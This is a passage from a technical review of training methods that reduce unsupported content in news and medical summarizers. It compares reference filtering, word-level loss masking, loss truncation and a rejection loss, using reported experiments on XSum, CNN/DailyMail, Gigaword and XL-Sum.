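An entailment model can catch problems other than unmatched names. In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki applied one to headlines. Their English data, from the Gigaword news collection, pair each headline with only the first sentence of its article, and their Japanese data use the first three sentences. Human judges found that the first sentence supported the headline in 70.3 percent of the English pairs, and that the full article did in 92.8 percent. Most of the noise in the English data therefore came from shortening the articles, and longer sources would have fixed it. The researchers filtered the pairs instead because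 longer sources take more computation to train on and the Japanese training set doesn't include the full articles.

The filter kept 71 percent of the 3.8 million English pairs and 49 percent of the 1.7 million Japanese ones. The researchers then trained summarizers from scratch. They also tried self-training, in which a model writes new headlines for the discarded articles to restore the training set to its original size.

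| Training data | ROUGE-1 | Headlines the entailment model accepted | Headlines a human judged truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all pairs | 35.8 | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| English, filtered | 35.2 | 91.5% | not rated |
| English, filtered plus self-training | 35.9 | 93.6% | 85.3% |
| Japanese, all pairs | 48.1 | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Japanese, filtered | 46.1 | 95.7% | not rated |
| Japanese, filtered plus self-training | 45.6 | 96.3% | 92.7% |

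The evidence from human ratings is thin. One person judged 109 headlines per system, so the gain was nine headlines in English and three in Japanese, and chance could easily account for the Japanese gain. Nobody rated the models trained with filtering alone. Those models do have entailment scores, but the scores come from the same classifier used to filter the training data.

The largest test of filtering is mFACE, which Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*. They fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters, on the XL-Sum news summaries in all 45 languages at once. They compared five kinds of training data:

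- All pairs.
- Only the pairs that passed the entailment filter, on average 41 percent of a language's examples.
- All pairs, with a marker in front of each article to indicate whether its reference had passed. At test time, every article got the "passed" marker.
- A random selection, with the same number of pairs per language as the filtered set.
- A selection of the same size, made up of the references that shared the most wording with their articles.

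For the first three, they kept two checkpoints, one with the best ROUGE score and one with the best entailment score on held-out data. Three raters fluent in the language then judged each summary, covering 100 test articles per language. The two right-hand columns give the share of summaries that raters found fully supported by the article and the share they considered good.

| Training data | Checkpoint chosen by | ROUGE-L | Entailment score | Fully supported | Good summary |
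|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | ROUGE | 33.7 | 64.3 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| All pairs | Entailment | 33.2 | 67.8 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 34.0 | 72.2 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 33.0 | 76.5 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All pairs with markers | ROUGE | 33.0 | 72.2 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| All pairs with markers | Entailment | 33.3 | 71.4 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Random selection | ROUGE | 33.4 | 69.6 | not rated | not rated |
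| Most shared wording | ROUGE | 33.1 | 67.4 | not rated | not rated |

Human raters scored the model trained on filtered data, with its checkpoint chosen by entailment, as the most faithful, and its lead over every other system was statistically significant. This is the best evidence that filtering works, because the ratings did not depend on the entailment model used to select both the data and the checkpoint.

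The increase from the worst score, 0.44, to the best, 0.52, comes partly from filtering and partly from choosing an earlier checkpoint. When checkpoints were chosen the same way, filtering added only 0.02 or 0.05. Among the checkpoints chosen by ROUGE, the model with markers scored higher than the filtered one (0.49 against 0.46). Even the best system added or distorted something in nearly half of its summaries.

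Shorter output doesn't explain the most faithful model's result. Its summaries averaged 87 percent of the length of the references, against 93 percent for the ordinary model with the checkpoint chosen by ROUGE. The shortest summaries, at 81 percent, came from one of the marker models and were less faithful.

### What filtering throws away

The main objection to removing whole examples is that it also discards the good text that makes up most of a bad reference. The entity-chain filter removed about 141,000 XSum references. At 23 words each, that is more than three million words, most of them probably supported by the articles.

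Removing whole examples discards more data when references are long. Suppose each sentence of a summary has an independent 10 percent chance of containing an unsupported detail. A perfect filter would then keep 90 percent of one-sentence summaries but only 12 percent of 20-sentence summaries. Nan and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting individual sentences, but that can leave a later "he" or "the company" with nothing to refer to. Adams and colleagues worked with hospital summaries, which are long and noisy, and revised the references partly to avoid shrinking the dataset.

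Filtering can leave small datasets with very few examples. The mFACE filter cut Scottish Gaelic from 1,313 training examples to 557, and Punjabi from 8,215 to about 2,300. Even so, with checkpoints chosen by ROUGE, the Gaelic entailment score rose from 57.4 to 68.1, while ROUGE-L fell only from 33.4 to 33.0. A random selection of 557 examples scored 58.7 on entailment, so in this language the choice of examples mattered much more than their number. But the same model also trained on about 184,000 filtered English examples and 43 other sets. A summarizer trained on 557 Gaelic examples alone might do far worse, and Aharoni and colleagues did not train one.

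Filtering may also change the kind of summary the model learns to write. Detectors are more likely to wrongly reject a reference that draws a conclusion from several paragraphs than one that copies its article. If an article names three victims and the reference says "three people", the entity-chain filter will probably find no "three" in the source and discard a faithful summary. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the references their filter rejects can be inferred from the document alone. The remaining training set has few examples from which a model can learn to count or combine facts.

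It is hard to tell from these experiments how large this bias is in practice. Matsumaru and colleagues measured how much of each generated headline's wording came from the source. In English, this share rose from 75.4 percent to 77.6 percent with filtering, and to 79.9 percent with both filtering and self-training. The measure can't show whether the increase came from fewer invented words or more copying. Copying alone doesn't seem to produce the gains, because in mFACE, training on the references that shared the most wording with their articles gave a lower entailment score than training on a random selection.

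### Whether a smaller clean set is enough

One reply to the objection is that pretrained models can already write and need few examples to learn a task. The ROUGE scores fit this. The Japanese headline models, trained from scratch, lost 2.0 points of ROUGE-1 when the filter removed half of their data. BART lost 0.2 when a third of XSum was removed, and the 14-billion-parameter mFACE model gained slightly when more than half of the examples in most languages were removed. The comparison is rough because the datasets and filters differ.

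In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on just 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Two medically trained annotators marked unsupported and wrong statements, and the team removed or replaced these by hand. The model trained on the original 100 summaries produced 2.60 such errors per summary, compared with 1.55 for the model trained on the cleaned versions. Both left out about the same number of key facts. 100 examples were too few for LED, an older and much smaller model, so the researchers trained it on about 80,000.

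They also gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt. It made 0.70 errors per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with the cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. Noisy examples seem to be worse than no examples for a model that strong. However, the test covered only 20 hospital stays, and the team repaired the references instead of deleting pairs. The work is evidence that a hundred clean examples can be enough, but a filter would have to find them. Labeling this set and another 100 summaries took each annotator 70 hours.

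A second reply is that a small clean set can beat a large noisy one. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) provides the most direct test, using a filtered collection called SummFC. The researchers scored every pair in CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the English part of XL-Sum with three detectors, including the arc model. They removed the worst quarter according to each detector, which left 53 to 58 percent of each dataset. Then they fine-tuned a small version of BART on the full data, the filtered data and a random selection of the same size as the filtered data.

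On XSum, training on the filtered set gave the best faithfulness scores from all three detectors. The arc model's average score rose from 0.420 with the full set to 0.447. ROUGE-2 was 21.5, against 21.8 for the full set and 20.3 for the random selection, so choosing good examples recovered most of the ROUGE-2 lost by training on fewer of them. XL-Sum showed the same pattern. On CNN/DailyMail, which has less noise, filtering improved the scores from some detectors but not others. The study had no human raters and scored the models with the same detectors it had used for filtering. A separate measure of how much a summary helps a language model fill in missing words in the article rose only from 0.0732 to 0.0738 on XSum.

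In this study and in mFACE, training on a random selection of examples also seemed to improve faithfulness, which complicates the case for filtering. Two of the three SummFC detectors rated the XSum model trained on a random selection as more faithful than the one trained on everything, and nearly as faithful as the filtered one. In mFACE, the entailment score was 64.3 with all pairs, 69.6 with a random selection and 72.2 with filtering, so random selection achieved about two thirds of the improvement. A smaller set often means fewer training steps, and Goyal, Xu and colleagues had found that errors on XSum increase as training goes on. Part of the benefit credited to filtering may therefore come from training less, which takes even less computation. However, the third detector, the arc model, gave the random XSum selection a slightly lower score than the full set, and mFACE reports single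 training runs.

Work from 2025 and 2026 tests these replies only indirectly. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) argues that noisy references are becoming less of a concern as foundation models replace summarizers trained for one task, but that they will still matter in pretraining and instruction tuning. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on machine-written examples, with and without two filters. Filtering raised the faithfulness score from 0.854 to 0.861 when a weak model had written the examples, but only from 0.853 to 0.854 when a stronger one had. ROUGE-L improved slightly in each case. The older studies show a similar pattern, with the largest gains on XSum and hardly any on CNN/DailyMail, so filtering seems to help most when the data are worst. No study seems to have used human raters to compare current large models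 trained on filtered and unfiltered collected references.

The strongest recent evidence for the data-loss objection comes from Huang and colleagues, who had four small models write about 112,000 summaries and used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful spans. Their baseline trained only on the summaries with nothing marked, a filter that discards 43 percent of the data. When they put the discarded summaries back and trained the models to avoid the marked words, faithfulness on dialogue summaries rose for all four models, by 0.13 to 0.17 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o provided both the marks and the ratings, but a separate metric, AlignScore, also rose for all four. The experiment shows that the discarded summaries contained information the models could use, but not how much the filter itself had helped, because they did not train on the unfiltered summaries in the ordinary way.

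## The case for masking unsupported words

Most of the words in a faulty reference are supported by the source, and removing the whole example discards them too. King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, marked unsupported words by hand in 20 XSum references and found that they made up about 18 percent of the text. In 20 CNN/DailyMail references, the share was under 2 percent.

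Suppose 18 percent of the words in all XSum references are unsupported, as in the sample of twenty, and that they all fall in the 76.9 percent of references that Maynez and colleagues found faulty. On average, about 77 percent of the words in a faulty reference are then supported. A perfect filter would discard 72 percent of the supported words in the training set, roughly 2.8 million, while a perfect mask would discard none. Twenty references are a small sample, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If 30 percent of the words were unsupported, the filter would still discard two thirds of the supported ones.

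Model-written summaries are similar. Huang and colleagues report that 8 to 43 percent of the tokens (words or word fragments) were hallucinated in summaries that GPT-4o judged unfaithful, depending on the model and dataset. On XSum articles the range was 12 to 20 percent.

Masking also reduces the training data lost to some detector errors. If a detector wrongly flags "three" in a reference that correctly counts three victims, masking loses only that word instead of the whole reference, as filtering would.

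Researchers have applied the same reasoning outside summarization. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, ignoring incorrect sentences in the better answer and correct sentences in the worse one. It reports large gains in factual accuracy, including on topics outside the training data. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) masks the tokens most likely to weaken a model's safety training. It ranks tokens across the whole dataset, so it can leave a clean example intact and mask many words in a bad one.

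### How masking changes the weight of an example

In the Leeds example, masking "John" and "43" cuts the summed loss from 13.9 over eleven words to 2.9 over nine. Each of the nine remaining words counts as much as before. Many training programs average the loss instead, and the result then depends on which words they count in the divisor.

| Loss | Before masking | After masking | Weight of each kept word |
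|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13.9 | 2.9 | 1, unchanged |
| Average over all eleven words | 1.26 | 0.26 | 1/11, unchanged |
| Average over the kept words | 1.26 | 0.32 | 1/9, up from 1/11 |

Dividing by the number of kept words raises the weight of each one by 22 percent, which is probably harmless here, but the increase grows as more words are masked. If the detector flagged nine of the eleven words, the remaining two would each count 5.5 times as much, and they might be words that carry little content, such as "a" and "for". *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning that kept 20 percent of tokens, puts the increase at about fivefold. If the detector flags every word, the program divides by zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends checking that at least one token is unmasked.

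Training programs usually average the loss over a batch of examples processed together. The standard loss function in PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, divides by the number of words the mask keeps. Every kept word in the batch then has the same weight, so a reference with two kept words counts for much less than one with twenty. Kept words still count for more in heavily masked batches than in clean ones. The effect on the model is harder to predict because common optimizers such as AdamW also use earlier updates to adjust the size of each new one, as *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out in a study of speech models.

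Goyal and Durrett write their masked loss as a sum, and Cao and colleagues divide theirs by the full length of the summary, so neither formula gives the kept words extra weight. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also divides by the full count to avoid adding this weight. The same study tried lowering the weight of the selected sentences without setting it to zero, which removed less of the unwanted content.

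### Masking experiments on XSum

The best-known test comes from Goyal and Durrett's 2021 paper. They started with a BART model that already had ordinary training on XSum and trained three versions of it further, each for ten passes through 50,000 XSum examples. The first version continued with ordinary training. The second used loss truncation, which skips the examples on which the model's loss is highest. For the third, the arc model flagged unsupported words in the references and the training program masked them. Each version then summarized the roughly 11,000 articles in the test set, except those used to train the arc model.

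| Training | Words flagged as unsupported | Sentences flagged as unfaithful | Human factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Arc-based masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

Seven crowd workers judged whether each summary was correct, for 50 articles. The human score is the average percentage of "correct" verdicts. The instructions warned the workers that most of the summaries would be at least mildly incorrect, which may have lowered all three scores but shouldn't have favored any one model.

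Masking reduced the flagged words by about a quarter and the flagged sentences by about a sixth. The detector that flagged them also chose the masks, so the human score is better evidence. The human score rose by 9.1 points, somewhat less than the 12.6-point rise in sentences that the detector accepted. Loss truncation gained only 1.7 points. Fifty articles are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the paper gives no margin of error, but the three models rank in the same order under the human verdicts and the detector.

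The experiment's most important omission is a model trained on examples filtered with the same detector. The detector flagged 74 percent of the ordinary model's summaries. If it flagged references at the same rate, filtering would have left about 13,000 of the 50,000 pairs, which might have been plenty for a model that could already write XSum summaries. The experiment shows that masking beats ordinary training, but not that keeping the supported words in flagged references helps.

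Goyal and Durrett also did not train a model with the same number of words masked at random. That control matters because, in the filtering studies, even a random selection of examples sometimes seemed to improve faithfulness. They report neither ROUGE nor the length or coverage of the summaries, so the masked model may have made fewer errors partly by including less. The starting model had already been trained on unmasked XSum references, so the experiment measured how far masking can undo a learned tendency to add unsupported content. A model that had never learned this tendency might do better.

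Cao and colleagues ran a test closer to that in their MUFASSA paper. They started from BART before any training on summaries, gave it three ordinary passes through the full XSum training set, and then switched to a masked loss:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ 1[m(yᵢ) > Q] log p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the length of the summary and m(yᵢ) is the MUFASSA score, which measures how much harder a word becomes to predict when part of the source is hidden. The bracket equals 1 if the score is above the cutoff Q and 0 otherwise. The training program keeps a running list of recent scores and sets Q at a chosen percentile of that list. The researchers tried three percentiles for XSum and settled on the 50th, so the mask covered about half of the words. That is far more than the 18 percent that King and colleagues marked as unsupported, so the mask must have removed many good targets along with the bad ones.

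They compared this model with five others. The first had only ordinary training, the second used loss truncation on single words instead of whole examples, and the third repeated Goyal and Durrett's arc-based masking. The fourth, CLIFF, learned to tell correct summaries from deliberately corrupted ones. The fifth was a version of MUFASSA that removed low-scoring names from the decoder's input as well as from the loss. For 80 articles, three people rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. SummaC is the entailment-based metric described earlier, and QuestEval checks whether questions about the summary and the article have the same answers in both.

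| Training on XSum | SummaC | QuestEval | ROUGE-L | Human faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.36 | 36.66 | 37.19 | 3.32 |
| Loss truncation by word | 24.52 | 37.12 | 34.60 | 3.41 |
| CLIFF | 24.60 | 36.94 | 36.43 | 3.45 |
| Masking with the arc model | 23.81 | 36.38 | 30.32 | not rated |
| Masking with MUFASSA | 24.63 | 37.22 | 33.77 | 3.45 |
| Deletion with MUFASSA | 24.85 | 36.75 | 34.66 | 3.59 |

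MUFASSA's masking improved both automatic faithfulness scores by a small but statistically significant amount. The human rating rose by 0.13, which was not significant. It was only 0.04 higher than the rating for loss truncation, which needs no detector. CLIFF got the same human rating as MUFASSA's masking and lost less than a point of ROUGE-L. Only the deletion model got a significantly higher human rating than ordinary training. Masking lowered ROUGE-L by 3.4 points, but raters scored its coverage of important content about the same as before (3.21, against 3.22). The share of words copied from the article rose from 75.7 to 78.0 percent. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

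On CNN/DailyMail, where errors are rarer, masking only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of words raised SummaC from 80.5 to 81.8 but lowered QuestEval from 60.2 to 60.0 and ROUGE-L by about half a point. These are all automatic metrics, and nobody rated the summaries by hand.

The arc model's result weakens the case for masking. Arc-based masking clearly helped in Goyal and Durrett's experiment, but here it scored below ordinary training on both faithfulness metrics and lost almost seven points of ROUGE-L. Cao and colleagues blame the dependency parser, which needs text in a different format from the natural text BART was pretrained on. If they are right, the problem is how the data was prepared, not masking itself, but they did not test this separately. Goyal and Durrett didn't report ROUGE, so their masked model may also have lost a lot of it. Their human ratings are still stronger evidence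 than small differences in SummaC and QuestEval, both of which are poor at telling faithful XSum summaries from unfaithful ones. But no other team seems to have reproduced the gain.

### What the model writes where a word was masked

When "John" has a weight of zero, the loss at that position doesn't raise or lower any word's probability, so the model has to learn what to write instead from pretraining and other examples.

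A short calculation shows what the other examples can teach. Take a context c, meaning a certain kind of article and a certain beginning of the summary. Suppose that the references continue with the word y in a share q(y) of cases, and that the detector leaves that word unmasked with probability k(y). The masked loss is lowest when the model predicts

p(y | c) = q(y) k(y) / Σ q(y′) k(y′)

where the sum runs over all possible next words y′. The model thus learns the mix of words that survives the mask.

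Suppose 100 articles give only a man's surname. Ninety of their references open with an unsupported first name, and the other ten open with "A man". Ordinary training teaches the model to start with a first name 90 percent of the time. A perfect mask excludes those first names from training, so only the other ten references teach the model how to start, and it learns to write "A man". Masking works best in cases like this, where a few careful references can determine the model's output.

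A real detector misses some of the names. The checkpoint that Goyal and Durrett used has 83.9 percent recall, so about 14 of the 90 first names would stay in the loss. Even with no false alarms, the model would have a 59 percent probability of starting with a first name.

If all 100 references open with a first name, even a perfect mask leaves nothing to learn from, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. As with filtering, the model will then probably still write full names, because it learned to from articles that give them.

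News writing has many conventions like this. King and colleagues found that all 43 XSum references they examined about football signings gave the player's full name, 88 percent gave his position and 78 percent gave the length of his contract, often without support from the article. In one case, the reference said that Cheltenham Town had signed the striker Brian Graham on a free transfer, but BART wrote that the club had signed the midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season. King and colleagues argue that a model will include a detail whenever its best guess is more probable than leaving the detail out. Masking removes the unsupported details from the targets, but hardly any references in this genre show how to report a signing without the player's first name.

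The words around a masked word can also lead the model to guess. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an article about a new cancer research centre in Manchester. The reference says that the plans "have received a £12.8m funding boost", but the article never gives the amount. BART's six most probable summaries all said that the university had been awarded money, but each gave a different amount, from £1.2m to £5m. If a mask covers only "£12.8m", the model still learns to write "have received a" and then has to continue the sentence. Similarly, the comma after "Smith" in the Leeds reference can lead the model to guess an age.

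Cao, Dong and colleagues point out that dropping words with a high loss doesn't teach the model the right ones. The same is true when a detector chooses the words to drop. Their own method gives the model an explicit option to reject the next word.

In one example from the MUFASSA paper, a masked model replaced one unsupported claim with another. The source article reports that the rugby player Hallam Amos needs shoulder surgery and hopes to return in February. The ordinary model wrote that he was out of the Six Nations, a tournament the article doesn't mention. The masked model wrote that he was out "for the rest of the season", which the article doesn't support either.

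Training on the text after the masked words can sometimes teach the model what masking alone does not. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to answer a question and then check the answer. It masks hallucinated answers but keeps the checking steps in the loss, so the model learns how to respond to a mistake. An XSum reference is a single sentence, with no later correction for the model to learn from.

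Recent summarization studies with word-level labels have mostly used them to teach the model about unsupported words. When Huang and colleagues trained on unfaithful summaries, they lowered the probability of the words marked as unsupported and left the supported words out of the loss. Their improvement over a filtered baseline therefore came from training on the unsupported words, and it can't show whether the supported words were worth keeping in the loss.

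Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, trained models to classify each token of a summary as faithful or corrupted, then used those models to write summaries. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on faithful tokens alone gave clearly worse results than training on a similar number of tokens of both kinds. Classifying tokens is a different task from predicting the next word, but the result suggests that models benefit from seeing which words are wrong, information that masking hides. Neither study trained a masked model for comparison.

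## The case for letting the training loss decide what to skip

Filtering and masking both depend on a detector, but the training loss might do the same job. The Leeds article doesn't give the man's first name, John, so a model assigns "John" a low probability, and the loss on that word is high. If unsupported content is generally harder to predict than supported content, the training program can skip whatever has the highest loss. This method, called loss truncation, needs no annotators or second model, and training already computes the loss.

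### What a bad reference does to log loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed the method after noticing that the standard loss puts no upper limit on the penalty for a single reference. If a model gives one reference a probability of zero, its total loss is infinite, however well it predicts the others. The model therefore has to give some probability to every reference in the data, including the bad ones.

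They illustrate this with numbers instead of text. Most of the numbers cluster around zero, and a smaller group is much higher. A single bell curve fitted by log loss is centred near 3, between the two groups, where there is hardly any data. Even this model's most probable output is poor, so picking carefully among its outputs doesn't help.

Kang and Hashimoto prefer a measure called distinguishability. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from the references or from the model, and the best possible classifier guesses which. The measure is

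TV = 1 − 2 × (the classifier's error rate)

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the classifier is wrong half the time, meaning it can't tell the model's texts from references, and 1 when it is never wrong. Because TV can't exceed 1, bad references have a limited effect. A model that ignores a bad tenth of the references and reproduces the rest perfectly has a TV of 0.1.

TV is hard to minimize directly, but log loss puts a limit on it. The KL divergence, written KL, is the log loss minus a constant that depends only on the references, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that TV² ≤ ½ KL. This is no help when one impossible reference makes KL infinite. Kang and Hashimoto therefore remove a fraction c of the references and prove that

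TV(model, all references)² ≤ ½ KL(kept references ‖ model) + 2c + c²

The TV distance from the model to the full set of references is at most its distance to the kept references plus the distance between the kept references and the full set, and this second term is at most c. The new bound follows from squaring the sum, applying Pinsker's inequality to the first term and using the fact that TV never exceeds 1. For the model that ignores a tenth of the references, the ordinary bound is infinite, while the new one limits TV to about 0.46.

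The bound holds whichever examples are removed, but trying every selection would take far too long, so dropping the examples with the highest loss serves as a shortcut. To support it, Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines from the Gigaword news collection by hand and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the source. One headline said Microsoft was releasing software on "Thursday", a day that does not appear in the source. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the rest, and over 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts. These losses appear to be totals over all the words in a headline, so differences in length may explain part of the gap.

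### Dropping whole examples

The training procedure has three steps:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss. Early losses say little about data quality, and a bad reference can still teach the model to write fluently.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and use it to estimate the cutoff above which the worst fraction c lies.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cutoff.

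This amounts to example filtering in which the model is the detector and the selection changes during training. For headlines, Kang and Hashimoto ran 100,000 ordinary updates followed by 100,000 with truncation, and set c to 0.6. At that setting 2c + c² is 1.56, and TV can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing and the argument for truncation depends on the experiments. That setting also drops far more than the 35 percent of headlines that contained new facts.

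One experiment used human ratings and the model's own probabilities to estimate how hard its output was to distinguish from the references, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Truncation raised the score from 0.55 to 0.58. The quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while the diversity component fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

To measure factual accuracy, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article, for 312 articles. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search (a standard way of looking for a high-probability output) and 3.63 for the human-written references. A model can score higher than the references because many of them contain facts that aren't in the article.

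However, the 3.79 reflects both truncation and a selection step, in which the researchers generated many headlines for each article and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. They did not have workers rate the truncated model without this step, or an ordinary model with it, so nobody knows how much each contributed. In Goyal and Durrett's later test on XSum, truncating whole examples gained only 1.7 points in human ratings, which suggests that truncation's contribution may be small.

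### From examples to words

A summary's average loss can hide a couple of unsupported words. The Leeds reference averages 1.26 per word. A faithful reference that rewords its article heavily could easily average 1.3, and truncation would drop the faithful one first. If the Leeds reference were 23 words long, with the extra words as easy to predict as its nine supported ones, its average would fall to about 0.77. The difference is obvious at the word level, where "John" has a loss of 5.0 and "43" has a loss of 6.0, while no other word exceeds 0.6.

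Goyal, Xu and colleagues moved truncation to the word level after studying what summarizers learn at each stage of training. They trained BART and PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, a set of media interviews, and examined ten checkpoints of each model, using 800 articles per dataset. All the models copied heavily at first. On XSum, BART reached the references' level of rewording after a tenth of its training, but its ROUGE-1 kept improving, from 41.9 to 44.7. Factual errors on XSum became more common with training, although the researchers had expected them to become rarer.

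This suggests a window early in training when the model can already summarize but hasn't yet learned to invent much. The researchers trained BART on XSum for 5,000 steps in the ordinary way. For another 5,000 steps, they skipped every word whose loss was above the median of recent word losses. They also trained a version that skipped whole summaries whose average loss was above the median. The share of sentences with errors fell once word skipping began, with about the same ROUGE and amount of rewording. Skipping whole summaries was no better than ordinary training. The researchers' explanation is that a 20-word summary typically contains only three or four wrong words, so the average hides them. An automatic detector counted the errors, and nobody rated these summaries by hand.

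In one training example, the reference calls a rugby player Jack Lam, but the article only calls him Lam. Truncation removed "Jack" from the loss and kept "Lam". It also removed "until 2018", which the article doesn't support. But it kept the second half of "flanker", another unsupported word. The model processes that word as two tokens, and "er" is easy to predict after "flank".

A cutoff at the median skips half the words, including many supported ones. King and colleagues found that 18 percent of the words in their small sample were unsupported. At that rate, at least 32 of every 50 skipped words would be supported. Even with perfect ranking, the model would lose about 39 percent of its supported targets, more than the arc-based detector would remove by mistake.

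### Giving the model a way to decline

As an alternative to truncation, Cao, Dong and colleagues added one extra entry to the model's vocabulary, which stands for rejecting the next word. If r is the probability of rejection and ℓ is the ordinary loss on the word when the model doesn't reject, the new loss is

(1 − r) × ℓ − α log(1 − r)

Raising r shrinks the first term, so a hard word adds less to the loss. The second term penalizes rejection, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed ℓ greater than α, the total is lowest at r = 1 − α/ℓ. With α set to 1, as in the main experiments, the best r for "John" is 0.8, which lowers the total from 5.0 to about 2.6. The best r is zero for all nine supported words in the Leeds reference, because none of them has a loss above 1.

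The model has to set r before it sees the next word, so r can't depend on "John" itself. Instead, the model has to learn which contexts tend to lead to unpredictable words. The advantage over truncation is that these contexts also come up when the model writes its own summaries. The model never outputs the rejection symbol. Beam search compares several candidate summaries, and a penalty weighted by λ lowers the scores of those that passed through positions with high r. For the article about the Manchester cancer centre, where BART invented a sum of money, this model wrote only that details of the centre had been revealed.

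The researchers applied the rejection loss only to names, numbers and other entities, after an initial period of ordinary training. They tested BART on 3,000 XSum articles and included both kinds of truncation. They used the arc model to judge whole summaries and a separate classifier to look for entities that were both unsupported and false.

| Training on XSum | Summaries accepted by the arc model | False entities | Words not in the article | ROUGE-1 |
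|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| Truncation, half of examples | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
| Truncation, half of words | 36.6% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 42.2 |
| Truncation, 70% of words | 41.7% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 35.5 |
| Rejection loss | 39.1% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 45.1 |
| Rejection loss, λ = 2 | 42.6% | 11.5% | 28.1% | 43.4 |
| Rejection loss, λ = 5 | 43.4% | 10.8% | 29.0% | 41.4 |

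The rejection loss improved both measures of faithfulness without lowering ROUGE-1 or increasing copying, while truncation made the models copy more. In these experiments, dropping half of the examples did slightly better than dropping half of the words. Goyal, Xu and colleagues had found the reverse, so the evidence for word-level truncation is mixed.

People also compared pairs of summaries for 150 articles, with λ set to 2. They preferred the rejection model in 59 cases and ordinary training in 35, and called the rest ties. They preferred the rejection model to word-level truncation in 48 cases and truncation in 39, a gap that chance could easily explain. The benefit also depends on having candidates to choose from. When the rejection model took the most probable word at each step, its error rate was almost the same as BART's.

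To see what the model rejects, the researchers gave it the beginnings of 240 machine-written summaries in which people had labeled every entity. It rejected 77.6 percent of the false entities, 13.0 percent of the supported ones, and only 25.4 percent of those that were true but missing from the article. It rejected 53 percent of all unsupported entities, which include both the false ones and the true but missing ones, and about 36 percent of its rejections were mistakes. The model seems to detect whether a detail is predictable, and a model can predict a true fact that it learned from other texts.

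### Whether high loss really marks unsupported text

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption directly on five datasets. Besides XSum and CNN/DailyMail, they used Cochrane (plain-language versions of medical abstracts) and two collections of simplified sentences, MedEasi and ASSET. They called a reference noisy if it contained an entity that a program couldn't find in the source. Before fine-tuning, noisy and clean references had about the same loss. These are the average losses after one pass through the data:

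| Dataset | Noisy references | Clean references | Unsupported entities | Supported entities in noisy references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

Noisy references had a higher average loss than clean ones in every dataset, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly. Most words in a summary are not entities, and these other words dominate the average. The loss on entities alone gave a much clearer signal in the first three datasets. On XSum, however, the signal was reversed, with a higher loss on supported entities than on unsupported ones.

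That reversal matters because XSum is the dataset where truncation is most needed, but it may come from the setup. All the runs started with a BART model already trained on XSum, and it may have memorized many of the unsupported names. The model's average loss on XSum before the extra training was about 19, which is hard to explain given that it had already been trained on that dataset.

Flores and Cohan then tried a finer version of truncation, which sums the loss on the entities alone and drops the whole example if that sum is too high. They compared it with two cleaning rules that check whether each entity appears in the source. If one doesn't, the first rule removes the sentence containing it and the second removes the whole example. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one entity missing from the source.

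| Dataset | Ordinary | Standard truncation | Entity-based truncation | Sentence removed | Example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

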